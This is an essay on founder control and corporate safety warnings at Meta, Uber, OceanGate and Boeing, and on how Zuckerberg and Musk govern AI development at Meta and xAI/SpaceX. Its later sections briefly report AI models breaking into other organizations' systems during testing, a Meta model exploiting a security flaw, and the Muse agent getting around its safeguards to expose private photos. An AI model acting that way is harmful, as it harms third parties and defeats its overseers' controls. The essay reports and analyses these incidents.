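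Zuckerberg defended the decision under oath at a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, as Hinchliffe (2026) describes in *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?* Meta had briefly disabled the filters and convened 18 experts, who advised that the filters could harm teenage girls. Zuckerberg said that the company had decided a complete ban would be too paternalistic, and that it would stop making or recommending such filters but let people use those that others made. WBHM's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta’s strategy to target ‘teens’ and ‘tweens’* (2026) reported that he called this a "balance" that let people express themselves. Meta also says that it bans filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery.

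Zuckerberg received the warning and rejected it. He may have accepted that the filters might harm some teenagers but given more weight to free expression than the experts did. Once he had decided, the objections had no effect. One employee, a mother of two, wrote to him that she respected and supported his decision, but added, "I don't think it's the right call." Meta's directors could have told him to ban the filters, but he had the power to replace the directors.

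A hired chief executive might have made the same decision. Dispersed investors had little financial reason to want a ban, and few people outside Meta knew about the dispute until the states' complaint became public in 2023. But a board could have dismissed a hired chief executive, so executives who disagreed with the decision could have appealed to it. Meta's rivals Google and Snap are poor comparisons because their founders also control them.

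### Teenage safety at a top-down company

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021 to study how teenagers fared on Instagram. Ortutay (2023) reports that Béjar emailed Mark Zuckerberg his own warning in autumn 2021, on the day the whistleblower Frances Haugen told Congress about harm to children on Meta's platforms. Béjar says Zuckerberg never replied.

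In August 2026 Béjar was the states' first witness in their trial against Meta in Oakland. Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026) reported his testimony that the company changed its products only when Zuckerberg ordered it. "If Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months," he said. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reported that he blamed the culture Zuckerberg had created for making safety features "practically impossible to deliver".

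Béjar's evidence partly supports the defenders of founder control, since a founder who can make major changes within months could do so for safety. But his evidence has limits. Under cross-examination, he agreed that Meta employed hundreds of people on safety, some of them well qualified. He also agreed that he had not worked directly with Zuckerberg during his second stint and had lacked access to some of the company's resources.

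Other safety proposals were rejected below the level of top leadership. George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's well-being team, told the Oakland jury about a feature that suggests a ten-minute pause after a long session. Only about two in every 1,000 teenagers used it, because they had to turn it on themselves. Instagram considered making it the default but decided that this would hurt its core metrics too much. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, adds that employees feared a large decline in those metrics, which several levels of managers would have had to explain to their superiors.

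Volichenko's account complicates the case for insulating founders from shareholders. Shareholders could not dismiss Zuckerberg for missing a target, but his managers still had to explain missed targets to their own bosses. A founder's votes protect the founder, but employees further down benefit only if the founder changes how the company measures and rewards their work.

In 2021 Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, asked for more staff to work on users' well-being. Susan Li, a finance executive, replied that staffing was too "constrained", according to documents that Silicon Republic summarized.

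Meta argued that it had made safety a priority. Miki Rothschild, a Meta executive, told the Tennessee jury that the company had hired more safety staff, collected less data from teenagers and made business sacrifices. The state responded with an internal chat suggesting that employees had weighed protections for teenagers against publicity benefits and return on investment (Swift, 2026, *Meta executive, Tennessee expert offer different views of teen protection priorities*). In another chat, a senior Meta researcher called the states' allegations "somewhat hard to refute" (MLex, 2026).

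Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits* reports that the executive in charge of Instagram's algorithm argued that protecting children also protects profits. Rothschild's claim of business sacrifices is more relevant to founder control because it describes caution at the expense of business.

### What the courts decided

Meta lost twice in court before the Oakland trial began. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman with products designed to keep her hooked, and awarded her $6 million, Claims Journal (2026) reported. She had said that beauty filters contributed to her body dysmorphia. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect children from predators. A judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million in August, mostly to fund treatment for young people, according to the Associated Press'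 *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

On 26 August Meta settled with 52 attorneys general. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that the deal ended the Oakland trial before Zuckerberg could testify. The judge signed it the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Tennessee, whose trial had reached Meta's defence, also joined and will receive more than $752 million, according to Masters's *Tennessee to Receive More Than $752 Million in Landmark Meta Settlement*. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It still faces other lawsuits over young people's mental health, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

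The settlement terms include a ban on cosmetic-procedure filters for users under 18, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes that courts can enforce these limits, which Meta could otherwise have changed like any company policy. State governments thus won much of what Meta's own executives had failed to get from Zuckerberg in 2020, though only for minors and after more than six years.

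*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) also describes a new route for warnings. Under the settlement, an independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and internal documents, and can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. A worried employee could therefore reach people Zuckerberg cannot fire.

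The money is a weaker deterrent. Meta will pay at least $12 billion and up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Even the higher figure averages about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta will pay the larger sum and accept the strictest time limits only if competitors accept similar terms, although Zuckerberg could have accepted those limits unconditionally without fear of dismissal.

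### Uber before and after its founder left

Investors can sometimes force out a founder they cannot outvote. In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former engineer at Uber, published an account of sexual harassment at the company and said its personnel department had dismissed her complaints. Uber hired the former US attorney general Eric Holder to investigate its culture. In June its board accepted all of Holder's recommendations, including one to reassign some of the duties of Travis Kalanick, the co-founder and chief executive.

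Later that month five large investors, led by the venture capital firm Benchmark, demanded that Kalanick resign. The New York Times reported that they had about 40% of the votes, which was not enough to remove him. But Uber was losing billions of dollars a year and would need more money, so a public fight with its main backers could have badly damaged it. Kalanick resigned within a day. Benchmark later put his own share of the votes at only about 16%, so he depended on allies in a way that Zuckerberg does not.

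Kalanick stayed on the board, and that September he appointed two directors without consulting the others. Uber moved to one vote per share in January 2018, as part of a large investment by the Japanese company SoftBank. By then Dara Khosrowshahi, a hired chief executive, was running the company.

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving operation, emailed executives and company lawyers about the safety of its test cars. According to a December 2018 report in The Information, Miller wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and that some of the people supervising the cars seemed to lack proper training. Five days after the email, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

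The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at a phone. In late 2017 Uber had reduced the crew in each test car from two people to one. The board mainly blamed the operator's inattention, but also blamed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators.

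The head of the self-driving unit, Khosrowshahi or the directors could have stopped the tests, and no controlling founder could have overruled them. They had only five days to act, though the accidents Miller described went back weeks. Khosrowshahi inherited some of the self-driving programme's problems from Kalanick, who had built it, but Uber decided to use a single operator after Kalanick had resigned. Removing a founder, even for good reasons, did not give Uber a reliable way to act on warnings.

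### OceanGate and a founder who risked his own life

Stockton Rush co-founded and ran OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in the *Titan*, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. In January 2018 David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, gave Rush a written report of defects in the vessel and objected that nobody had properly tested the hull for hidden flaws. Rush fired him within days. Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, and OceanGate sued him. They settled later that year, and the complaint went no further.

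In June 2023 the *Titan* imploded on its way to the wreck, killing Rush and four other people. OceanGate had replaced the original hull by then after finding a crack in it, so Lochridge had not identified the exact flaw that killed them. But his objection to how the company tested and approved its work also applied to the new hull.

The US Coast Guard's 2025 report gave inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection as the main causes of the *Titan*'s implosion. It found that OceanGate kept using the submersible after monitoring data showed signs of hull damage in 2022. It also described how fear of dismissal discouraged employees from raising safety concerns. The investigators thought that if OSHA had acted faster on Lochridge's complaint, OceanGate might have complied with safety rules or abandoned the *Titanic* dives.

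OceanGate's board did not stop Rush. Most builders of passenger submersibles have an outside body certify their vessels. Such a body could have refused to approve the *Titan*, but Rush chose not to seek certification. He also operated in international waters and called his passengers "mission specialists", which helped him avoid the rules for passenger vessels.

Rush's death shows why a leader's personal stake is not a reliable safeguard. He piloted the *Titan* himself, but since he did not believe the danger was serious, risking his own life did not make him careful.

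### Boeing's warnings under dispersed ownership

Boeing had no controlling shareholder, and warnings failed to prevent disaster there too. Two of its new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

A US House of Representatives committee described the earlier warnings in a 2020 report. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design. Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if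 the 737 MAX required pilots to train in a simulator.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. After the first crash he wrote to Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and then to the directors, but production continued. Investigators did not attribute the crashes to conditions in the factory, so acting on Pierson's warning might not have prevented them.

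Boeing's directors had the power over Muilenburg that Meta's directors lack over Zuckerberg. Shareholders later sued Boeing's directors for neglecting safety, and in 2021 the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn allowed the main claim to proceed. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular reports about it. The directors held their first call about the 2018 crash 25 days after it happened, and attendance was optional. They dismissed Muilenburg in December 2019, nine months after the second crash.

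The regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration, did little better. After the first crash, it estimated that the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a software fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

### What a few disasters can show

In these cases, warnings failed under both founder control and dispersed ownership. Meta's executives and OceanGate's director of marine operations reached the person in charge, lost the argument and had no effective appeal inside the company. Boeing's board could overrule its chief executive, but the directors had not arranged to hear about safety, so that power did not help prevent the crashes. Founder control can speed up decisions and make bad ones harder to reverse, while under dispersed ownership the board can reverse a bad decision only if somebody tells it in time.

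The cases do not show how often either kind of company ignores warnings. Suppose 1,000 controlling founders and 1,000 hired chief executives each receive a serious safety warning. In each group, 300 override it, and 30 of those decisions end in disaster. Suppose also that journalists find founders more interesting, so they make 20 of the founders' disasters famous but only 10 of the executives'. Readers would then know of 30 disasters, all of which followed an ignored warning and two thirds of which happened under founders. Yet both groups would have overridden warnings equally often, and nine in ten of those decisions would not have ended in disaster.

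Companies that heeded a warning rarely become famous for it, because the accident does not happen. Engineers at a company like Boeing raise thousands of questions about a new aircraft, and most have a satisfactory answer, but after a crash the few that mattered look much more obvious than they did at the time. Lawsuits also favour damaging evidence. Lawyers for the states could search Meta's internal messages for the worst ones and had no reason to show the jury the safety proposals that Zuckerberg approved.

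A better test would start with all the warnings inside many companies, including those that led nowhere. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, two accounting researchers, took a similar approach, studying more than a million reports that employees of listed US companies made through internal hotlines. Companies with more reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines, which suggests that many reports can be a sign that employees expect someone to listen. Similar data, grouped by who controls each company, could show whether employees at founder-controlled companies speak up less often and whether their warnings lead to fewer changes.

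## Mark Zuckerberg: sole authority over Meta's AI decisions

A Meta employee who thinks an AI model is too dangerous to release can report the problem under a written procedure. The report's effect depends on who besides Zuckerberg can stop the release and how seriously he takes the danger.

### What his votes let him decide

Zuckerberg holds 60.8% of Meta's votes, but his share of the votes at a meeting is larger because some other shareholders do not take part. Meta (2026) reported that holders of about 1,758 million one-vote shares and 342 million ten-vote shares attended the May meeting, in person or by proxy. Nearly all the ten-vote shares are his, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, so he had about 66% of the votes there. A proposal on Meta's dual-class structure received 26.5% of the vote. Meta does not publish results by class of share, but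 if every ten-vote share opposed the proposal, at least 78% of the one-vote shares that voted supported it.

Meta warns investors in its annual reports that Zuckerberg can decide every shareholder vote, including director elections and votes on any merger or sale of the company. It adds that he may vote his shares in his own interest. According to the governance data company Boardroom Alpha, Meta defends this arrangement by pointing to its lead independent director and independent board committees.

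### Who can stop a release

Meta published its first rules for dangerous models, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025. The current version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers catastrophes from cyberattacks, from chemical and biological weapons, and from loss of human control over AI. A model goes through four steps before release:

1. Staff test it without its safety measures, to see whether it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe.
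2. The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, and the Director of Alignment and Risk rate the danger as critical, high, or moderate or lower.
3. If the rating is high or critical, Meta adds safeguards and checks that they bring the risk down to moderate or lower.
4. Wang or the director approves the release, asks for more testing or demands more safeguards.

The director works under Wang, and the rules give Zuckerberg, as chief executive, no part in approving releases. Under those rules, Wang could refuse to release a model that Zuckerberg wanted to launch. But Zuckerberg could replace Wang, and the board does not have the power to overrule Zuckerberg. Employees who report a breach of the rules have a similar problem, because their reports go to an internal governance team, Wang and the director, the last two of whom approve releases.

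Meta promised in its earlier framework to "stop development" of any model with a critical risk that it could not reduce. The new version lets development continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". In practice this may be much the same, since Meta still requires safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate. The new version also adds loss of control to the risks it covers. But Meta has replaced a plain promise to stop with a standard that it interprets itself.

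In August 2026 Zuckerberg announced another check, under which Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). He argued that decisions about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should not rest with him alone, as Khaosod English's *What did Mark Zuckerberg said in his 6,500-word AI manifesto?* (2026) summarizes. This is a real concession from someone with a majority of the votes. But the board would not necessarily approve each release, and if the independent board is Meta's board of directors, Zuckerberg elects its members.

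Zuckerberg has accepted a firmer limit on his authority before. In 2019, Facebook set up an Oversight Board to decide which posts could stay on the site, and he said its decisions would bind the company even if he disagreed, according to AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019). That board has no authority over AI models. A similar body with the power to block a model's release would be a stronger check than the one he announced in August.

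The government did little to restrain him either. In June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to submit its AI for federal review, according to a New York Times report described in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September, Zuckerberg reportedly called President Trump about a proposed AI regulator (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*).

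### From doomsday talk to superintelligence for everyone

Zuckerberg has long thought that people exaggerate the danger of AI. Answering questions on Facebook in July 2017, he said he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called such talk "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

From 2023 Meta let outsiders download its Llama models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model, alter it or strip out its safeguards, and Meta cannot take them back. In a July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer because more people could inspect them and large institutions with the same technology could hold off smaller bad actors. But in April 2024 he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop sharing its models if their abilities changed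 so much that sharing them became irresponsible.

By July 2025, Zuckerberg believed that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta's systems had slowly begun to improve themselves, according to a note reproduced by VentureBeat. He wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence". He also wrote that Meta would need to be careful about which models it released openly. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to*, took this as a sign that Meta might release fewer.

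Meta returned to open releases in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model that can run on a personal computer, and promised to open a version of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published the same day, Zuckerberg argued for distributing superintelligence widely instead of centralizing it. He told Axios that he worried more about centralization than about any of the specific risks others were discussing. He also wrote that a policy that delayed American models by even a month could help foreign competitors overtake them.

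These beliefs largely determine what founder control does for safety at Meta. A founder who mainly fears that too few people will have powerful AI will use his protected position to spread it, which is good stewardship if he is right. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) cites Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group critical of Zuckerberg, who said that open systems help people defend themselves against AI-assisted hacking. Mike Masnick wrote on Techdirt, his blog with Bode, that he agreed with Zuckerberg about decentralized AI but that Zuckerberg was the last person to trust to deliver it. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter than people when companies could not contain the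 models they already had.

The newsletter Platformer points out that the policies Zuckerberg supports in his essay, such as faster approval of data centres and fewer limits on training data, would also help Meta's business. He may hold these views sincerely. But since he would act the same way out of belief or self-interest, his actions are weak evidence of which he would put first if they conflicted.

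### Why he rejected a coordinated slowdown

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down together. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him, but Zuckerberg refused. He explained his refusal most fully in a social media post quoted in Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months but Rejects Calls* (2026).

He argued that competition rewards safety because "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (agents that don't do what their users want). Some evidence supports this. After models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organizations' systems during testing, the technology analyst Patrick Moorhead said that business customers were giving security more weight when choosing suppliers (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). But customers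 mainly demand protection for themselves. The organizations that the models attacked had not chosen to use them, and a customer planning a cyberattack would prefer an agent that obeyed every instruction.

Zuckerberg also said that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. Meta's history shows that liability can work, but slowly. Meta had settled claims over harm to children only a month earlier (Kitson, 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). Liability is also a weak deterrent to a catastrophe that would cost far more than Meta could pay.

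He also argued that each company can slow down alone when it finds a problem. "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination," he said in an interview quoted by Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). He is among the leading executives best placed to do this, because shareholders could not dismiss him for it. But a company that pauses alone may fall behind, and Zuckerberg had warned a month earlier that even a short delay to American models could be damaging. If he believes that, he has a strong reason not to pause Meta's best model unless competitors pause theirs too.

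Zuckerberg proposed his own form of restraint, in which companies would commit most of their computing power to serving people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, reports that Meta is making this commitment. Outsiders could check it if Meta published the figures. Serving people is also how Meta makes money, and the company expects to spend more than $130 billion this year on AI chips and other infrastructure, so even a small remainder would support a great deal of research. Zuckerberg also wants more independent evaluators and says Meta's AI division already uses outside testers in several areas.

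### The months Meta held back Muse

Zuckerberg's main evidence that a company can restrain itself is Muse, a personal agent that connects to a user's email, calendar, payments and other accounts and acts for them, for example by booking travel or selling a car. He wrote that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to do the same. If investors would have forced a less powerful chief executive to launch it, the delay is the best argument for founder control at Meta.

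When Muse came out on 8 September 2026, Katie Paul reported for Reuters that Meta had put off the release in April, about five months earlier. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said the company had done so to make the agent more secure, and that the extra work had allowed it to "hit the minimum bar". Meta's protections include a second agent that monitors what Muse plans to do and sometimes makes it ask for permission. In June Meta also hired three founders of the security start-up Virtue AI, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026).

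This account comes only from two Meta executives, one promoting a product and the other arguing against a slowdown. As reported, it does not make clear what was wrong in April or who decided to wait. The extra months did not fix everything. In the week of the launch, an employee reported that an agent asked to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party had got around its safeguards and exposed someone's private iCloud photos. Another employee found that Muse sometimes stopped a monitoring task for no apparent reason. A third had found it so useful on a three-week honeymoon that it became "the third participant". Meta did not comment on the specific incidents.

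Meta kept releasing AI models throughout the delay. The dates below come from Fortune (2026), Weiss (2026), *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, Osmonbekov, Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) and Paul.

| 2026 | Release |
|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark, a new model (Meta postpones the Muse agent) |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| 5 August | Muse Code, an agent that writes software |
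| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, with open weights |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 |
| 8 September | The Muse agent |

So Meta held back one product but did not slow down in developing the underlying technology. It launched Muse Code the day before it confirmed that one of its models had exploited a security flaw during outside testing. The testing company, Irregular, had accidentally given the model internet access.

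The delay probably cost Meta little in immediate revenue. Muse's basic version is free, and subscriptions cost $20 or $100 a month. If five million people had paid $20 a month for the five months, Meta would have earned $500 million, or about 0.25% of its 2025 revenue. The loss of market position could have been more serious, because Muse was central to Meta's plan to earn money outside advertising. A chief executive under pressure to justify enormous spending might well have launched it in April. But no evidence has emerged that investors wanted an earlier launch or that Zuckerberg had to resist them.

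Microsoft, whose chief executive can be removed, made a very similar decision in June 2024. Days before the planned launch, it postponed Recall, a feature that saves frequent images of the user's screen, because security researchers had shown how easily an intruder could read the stored data. Microsoft did not release the feature widely until April 2025. Outside criticism forced Microsoft's decision, while Meta seems to have acted on its own, which is to Zuckerberg's credit. But both companies were protecting their own customers and reputations from a product that could expose private data. The Muse delay is therefore good evidence that Zuckerberg will postpone a product to protect Meta's customers and reputation, but much weaker evidence that he would withhold a powerful model to protect people who are not its customers.

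### AI companions and teenagers

Zuckerberg decided differently when his staff wanted stricter limits on AI companions, chatbots with invented personalities that users can befriend or flirt with. In January 2026, internal messages became public in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. According to Reuters, child-safety staff had objected in early 2024 to companions designed for romantic role-play. Nick Clegg, the head of global affairs, feared that teenagers might use the companions mainly for such role-play and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for it.

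According to notes of a meeting that February, Zuckerberg wanted less restrictive rules than staff had proposed, and wanted Meta to emphasize choice and non-censorship. The next month, an employee wrote that colleagues had pushed hard to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge of the chatbots had refused, saying this was Zuckerberg's decision.

Zuckerberg wrote none of these messages, so they show only what employees understood him to want. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking and said the documents showed Zuckerberg had told staff to keep explicit companions away from younger users and to stop adults from creating romantic companions that were under 18.

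Other people at Meta were responsible for some of the failures. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal rulebook that allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rulebook. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called those passages a mistake and removed them after Reuters asked.

Later that month Meta changed course and said it was training its chatbots not to discuss romance or self-harm with teenagers. In October, about 19 months after the employee described Zuckerberg's refusal, it announced that parents would be able to block private chats with AI characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready.

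Meta could correct this decision because it runs the chatbots on its own computers and could add a parental control to all of them at once. It could not do that to copies of an open model that people had already downloaded. If Zuckerberg overrode a warning about such a model and turned out to be wrong, neither press coverage nor a court order could get the weights back.

### What a removable chief executive might have done differently

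Zuckerberg did not need his voting control to reject a coordinated slowdown. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued similarly that week that companies should pause if they find a product unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". Huang is also a founder, but he owns less than 4% of Nvidia and its shares carry one vote each, so investors could remove him. They had little reason to object, since Nvidia sells the chips that faster AI development requires. Founder control also does not explain why Meta held out against federal review, since Google had agreed to it and Google's founders control its parent company.

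Zuckerberg's control is more likely to have affected Meta's decision to release open models. Meta spends billions of dollars developing its models, and a hired chief executive under pressure from investors for returns might have charged for all of them. This is uncertain, because companies without a controlling founder, such as OpenAI, also publish open models. But if Zuckerberg's votes did make a difference, they probably led Meta to distribute its technology more freely. That would help people defend themselves if he is right about the risks, but if he is wrong, Meta could not withdraw a dangerous model it had released.

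Zuckerberg's voting control may have mattered most in keeping Meta competitive in AI at all. After Meta's Llama 4 models failed in 2025, he spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI, hired its chief executive, Wang, and offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A hired chief executive might have lost the job after such a failure, or faced a board that preferred to buy AI from another company. By October 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder ranked among the most capable models.

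In *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, an essay in The Argument, Yank-Jacobs (2026) argues that this recovery makes Zuckerberg's views dangerous. While Meta lagged behind, its attitude to safety hardly affected anyone else. Now that it can compete with the best, companies that spend time on safeguards risk losing ground to it. Yank-Jacobs also accuses Zuckerberg of changing his principles to suit the political moment, citing his reversals on misinformation and free expression.

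The accusation of inconsistency fits Zuckerberg's record on social media better than his record on AI, where he has played down the risk of catastrophe since 2017. But the argument about competition holds whether or not he is sincere. If he is wrong about the danger, his control of Meta has still added another frontier developer, run by someone who sees little reason to slow down and whom nobody can remove.

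## Elon Musk: changing views on AI risk and control of xAI

Elon Musk is a better test than Zuckerberg of how a founder who fears AI would use controlling power, because Zuckerberg has long played down the danger. Musk has warned since 2014 that AI could destroy humanity, and he controls a large AI developer even more firmly than Zuckerberg controls Meta.

### From a benefit corporation to a division of SpaceX

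Musk registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a public benefit corporation, which committed it on paper to a public purpose as well as profit. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024 without announcing it. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for putting profit ahead of its charitable mission. Dropping the status ended xAI's commitment but took little protection away from the public, because benefit status gives outsiders almost no power over a company.

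xAI bought X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the companies as being under common control, meaning that Musk was on both sides of each deal. The second merger gave xAI a steadier source of money. On the adjusted figures for 2025 that Semafor reported, SpaceX's satellite business made $7.1 billion, while its AI business, including X, lost $1.2 billion. As a separate company, xAI had to keep persuading investors to fund its losses. Musk can now cover some of them with satellite revenue, much as Zuckerberg pays for AI with advertising.

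He can also use one-vote stock to buy other companies while giving up little control. After SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, which makes an AI coding agent, Webull estimated that the deal would lower his share of the votes by less than one percentage point.

### Why only Musk can remove Musk

SpaceX's directors have no right to dismiss Musk, whereas Meta's directors can dismiss Zuckerberg, although he could replace them for trying. Under SpaceX's first listing document, as quoted in *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026), only a majority of the Class B shares, voting separately, can remove Musk from his positions as director, chairman and chief executive. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Musk held 93.6% of them when SpaceX filed in May, according to investingLive (2026). Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard critic of perpetual dual-class stock, told Reuters that the provision was "not common".

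If every other director believed that Musk was about to release a catastrophically dangerous model, they could ask the Class B holders to remove him, but he would outvote the other holders. They could also order him not to release it, but he could then replace them. CII pointed out that Class B holders separately elect, and can remove, 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share exists. Musk also holds a majority of all the votes, so he can choose the remaining directors.

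That first filing put his share of all votes at 85.1%. The amended listing documents projected 82.4%, but post-listing estimates by Webull and by Sonnenfeld and Tian are close to 85%. The difference hardly matters, because he could keep his job with far fewer votes. Class B shares become one-vote shares when sold to anyone outside Musk's circle of family and trusts, so selling his would not give the buyers a vote on his removal. By a rough calculation from the filings, he could sell until he owned only about 3% of SpaceX's stock and still outvote the other Class B holders. A founder who relies on ten-vote shares alone needs about 9.1% of the stock to control half of all votes.

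In January 2024 Musk argued for less power at Tesla than he has at SpaceX, where nobody can overturn him. He wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of its votes, which he described as enough to be influential but "not so much that I can't be overturned".

Before the listing, public pension officials Levine, DiNapoli and Frost objected in *Letter to SpaceX re* that Musk would be "unfireable" without his own consent. Fortune (2026) found that the filing that followed contained every provision they had criticized.

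Smaller interventions are difficult too. Under the rules in SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a shareholder who wants to put a proposal on the ballot, such as a request for a report on AI safety, must own at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares. The shareholder must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than a fifth of the votes, so no proposal can qualify unless its sponsor asks Musk for support. Shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf need 3% of its shares, which would be worth $30 billion if SpaceX were valued at $1 trillion.

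Musk's pay also rewards growth. In January 2026 the board granted him a billion Class B shares, which he earns in stages if SpaceX's market value rises to as much as $7.5 trillion and it establishes a colony of a million people on Mars. A second award of about 302 million shares depends on a market value of up to $6.565 trillion and on enormous data centres in space. If SpaceX's total number of shares stayed as it was at the listing, the second award would be worth roughly $150 billion at its highest target. Neither award has a condition about the safety of SpaceX's AI. Musk can already vote all these shares, although he has not earned them.

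### What Musk has said about the risk

Musk began warning about AI years before he had an AI company to promote, which is a good reason to think he was sincere. In the table, the 2014 wording comes from Afifi-Sabet's *With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon* (2026), and the 2024 estimate comes from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024). The July 2026 remarks come from *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of his interview with The Economist. The August remarks come from Landymore's *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (2026), which relays a report in The Information. *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, covers his December interview with Tablet magazine.

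| Date | What he said about the danger | What he did or recommended |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | "We are summoning the demon" | Suggested government oversight |
| December 2015 | – | Co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit counterweight to Google |
| March 2023 | – | Signed a letter asking for a six-month pause on models stronger than GPT-4 |
| July 2023 | – | Launched xAI, saying he would pause advanced AI if he could |
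| October 2024 | 10% to 20% chance that it "goes bad" | Was raising billions of dollars for xAI |
| July 2026 | "It's not zero" | Said we probably shouldn't press a stop button |
| August 2026 | AI will inevitably become uncontrollable | Told staff that SpaceX had to build it first |
| September 2026 | – | Supported Amodei's proposal for a joint slowdown |
| December 2026 | Chance of AI killing all or nearly all people is "not zero" | – |

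Musk's stated odds of an AI disaster have barely changed. In 2024 he used both "not zero" and 10% to 20% in the same answer, so "not zero" does not necessarily mean he has lowered his estimate. In September 2026 Senator Ted Cruz recalled that Musk had given the 10% to 20% range on Cruz's podcast and had said the disaster might come within five to ten years, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). When The Economist asked whether he still believed it, Musk replied that the universe would end anyway. He may have lowered his estimate privately, but he has not given a lower figure.

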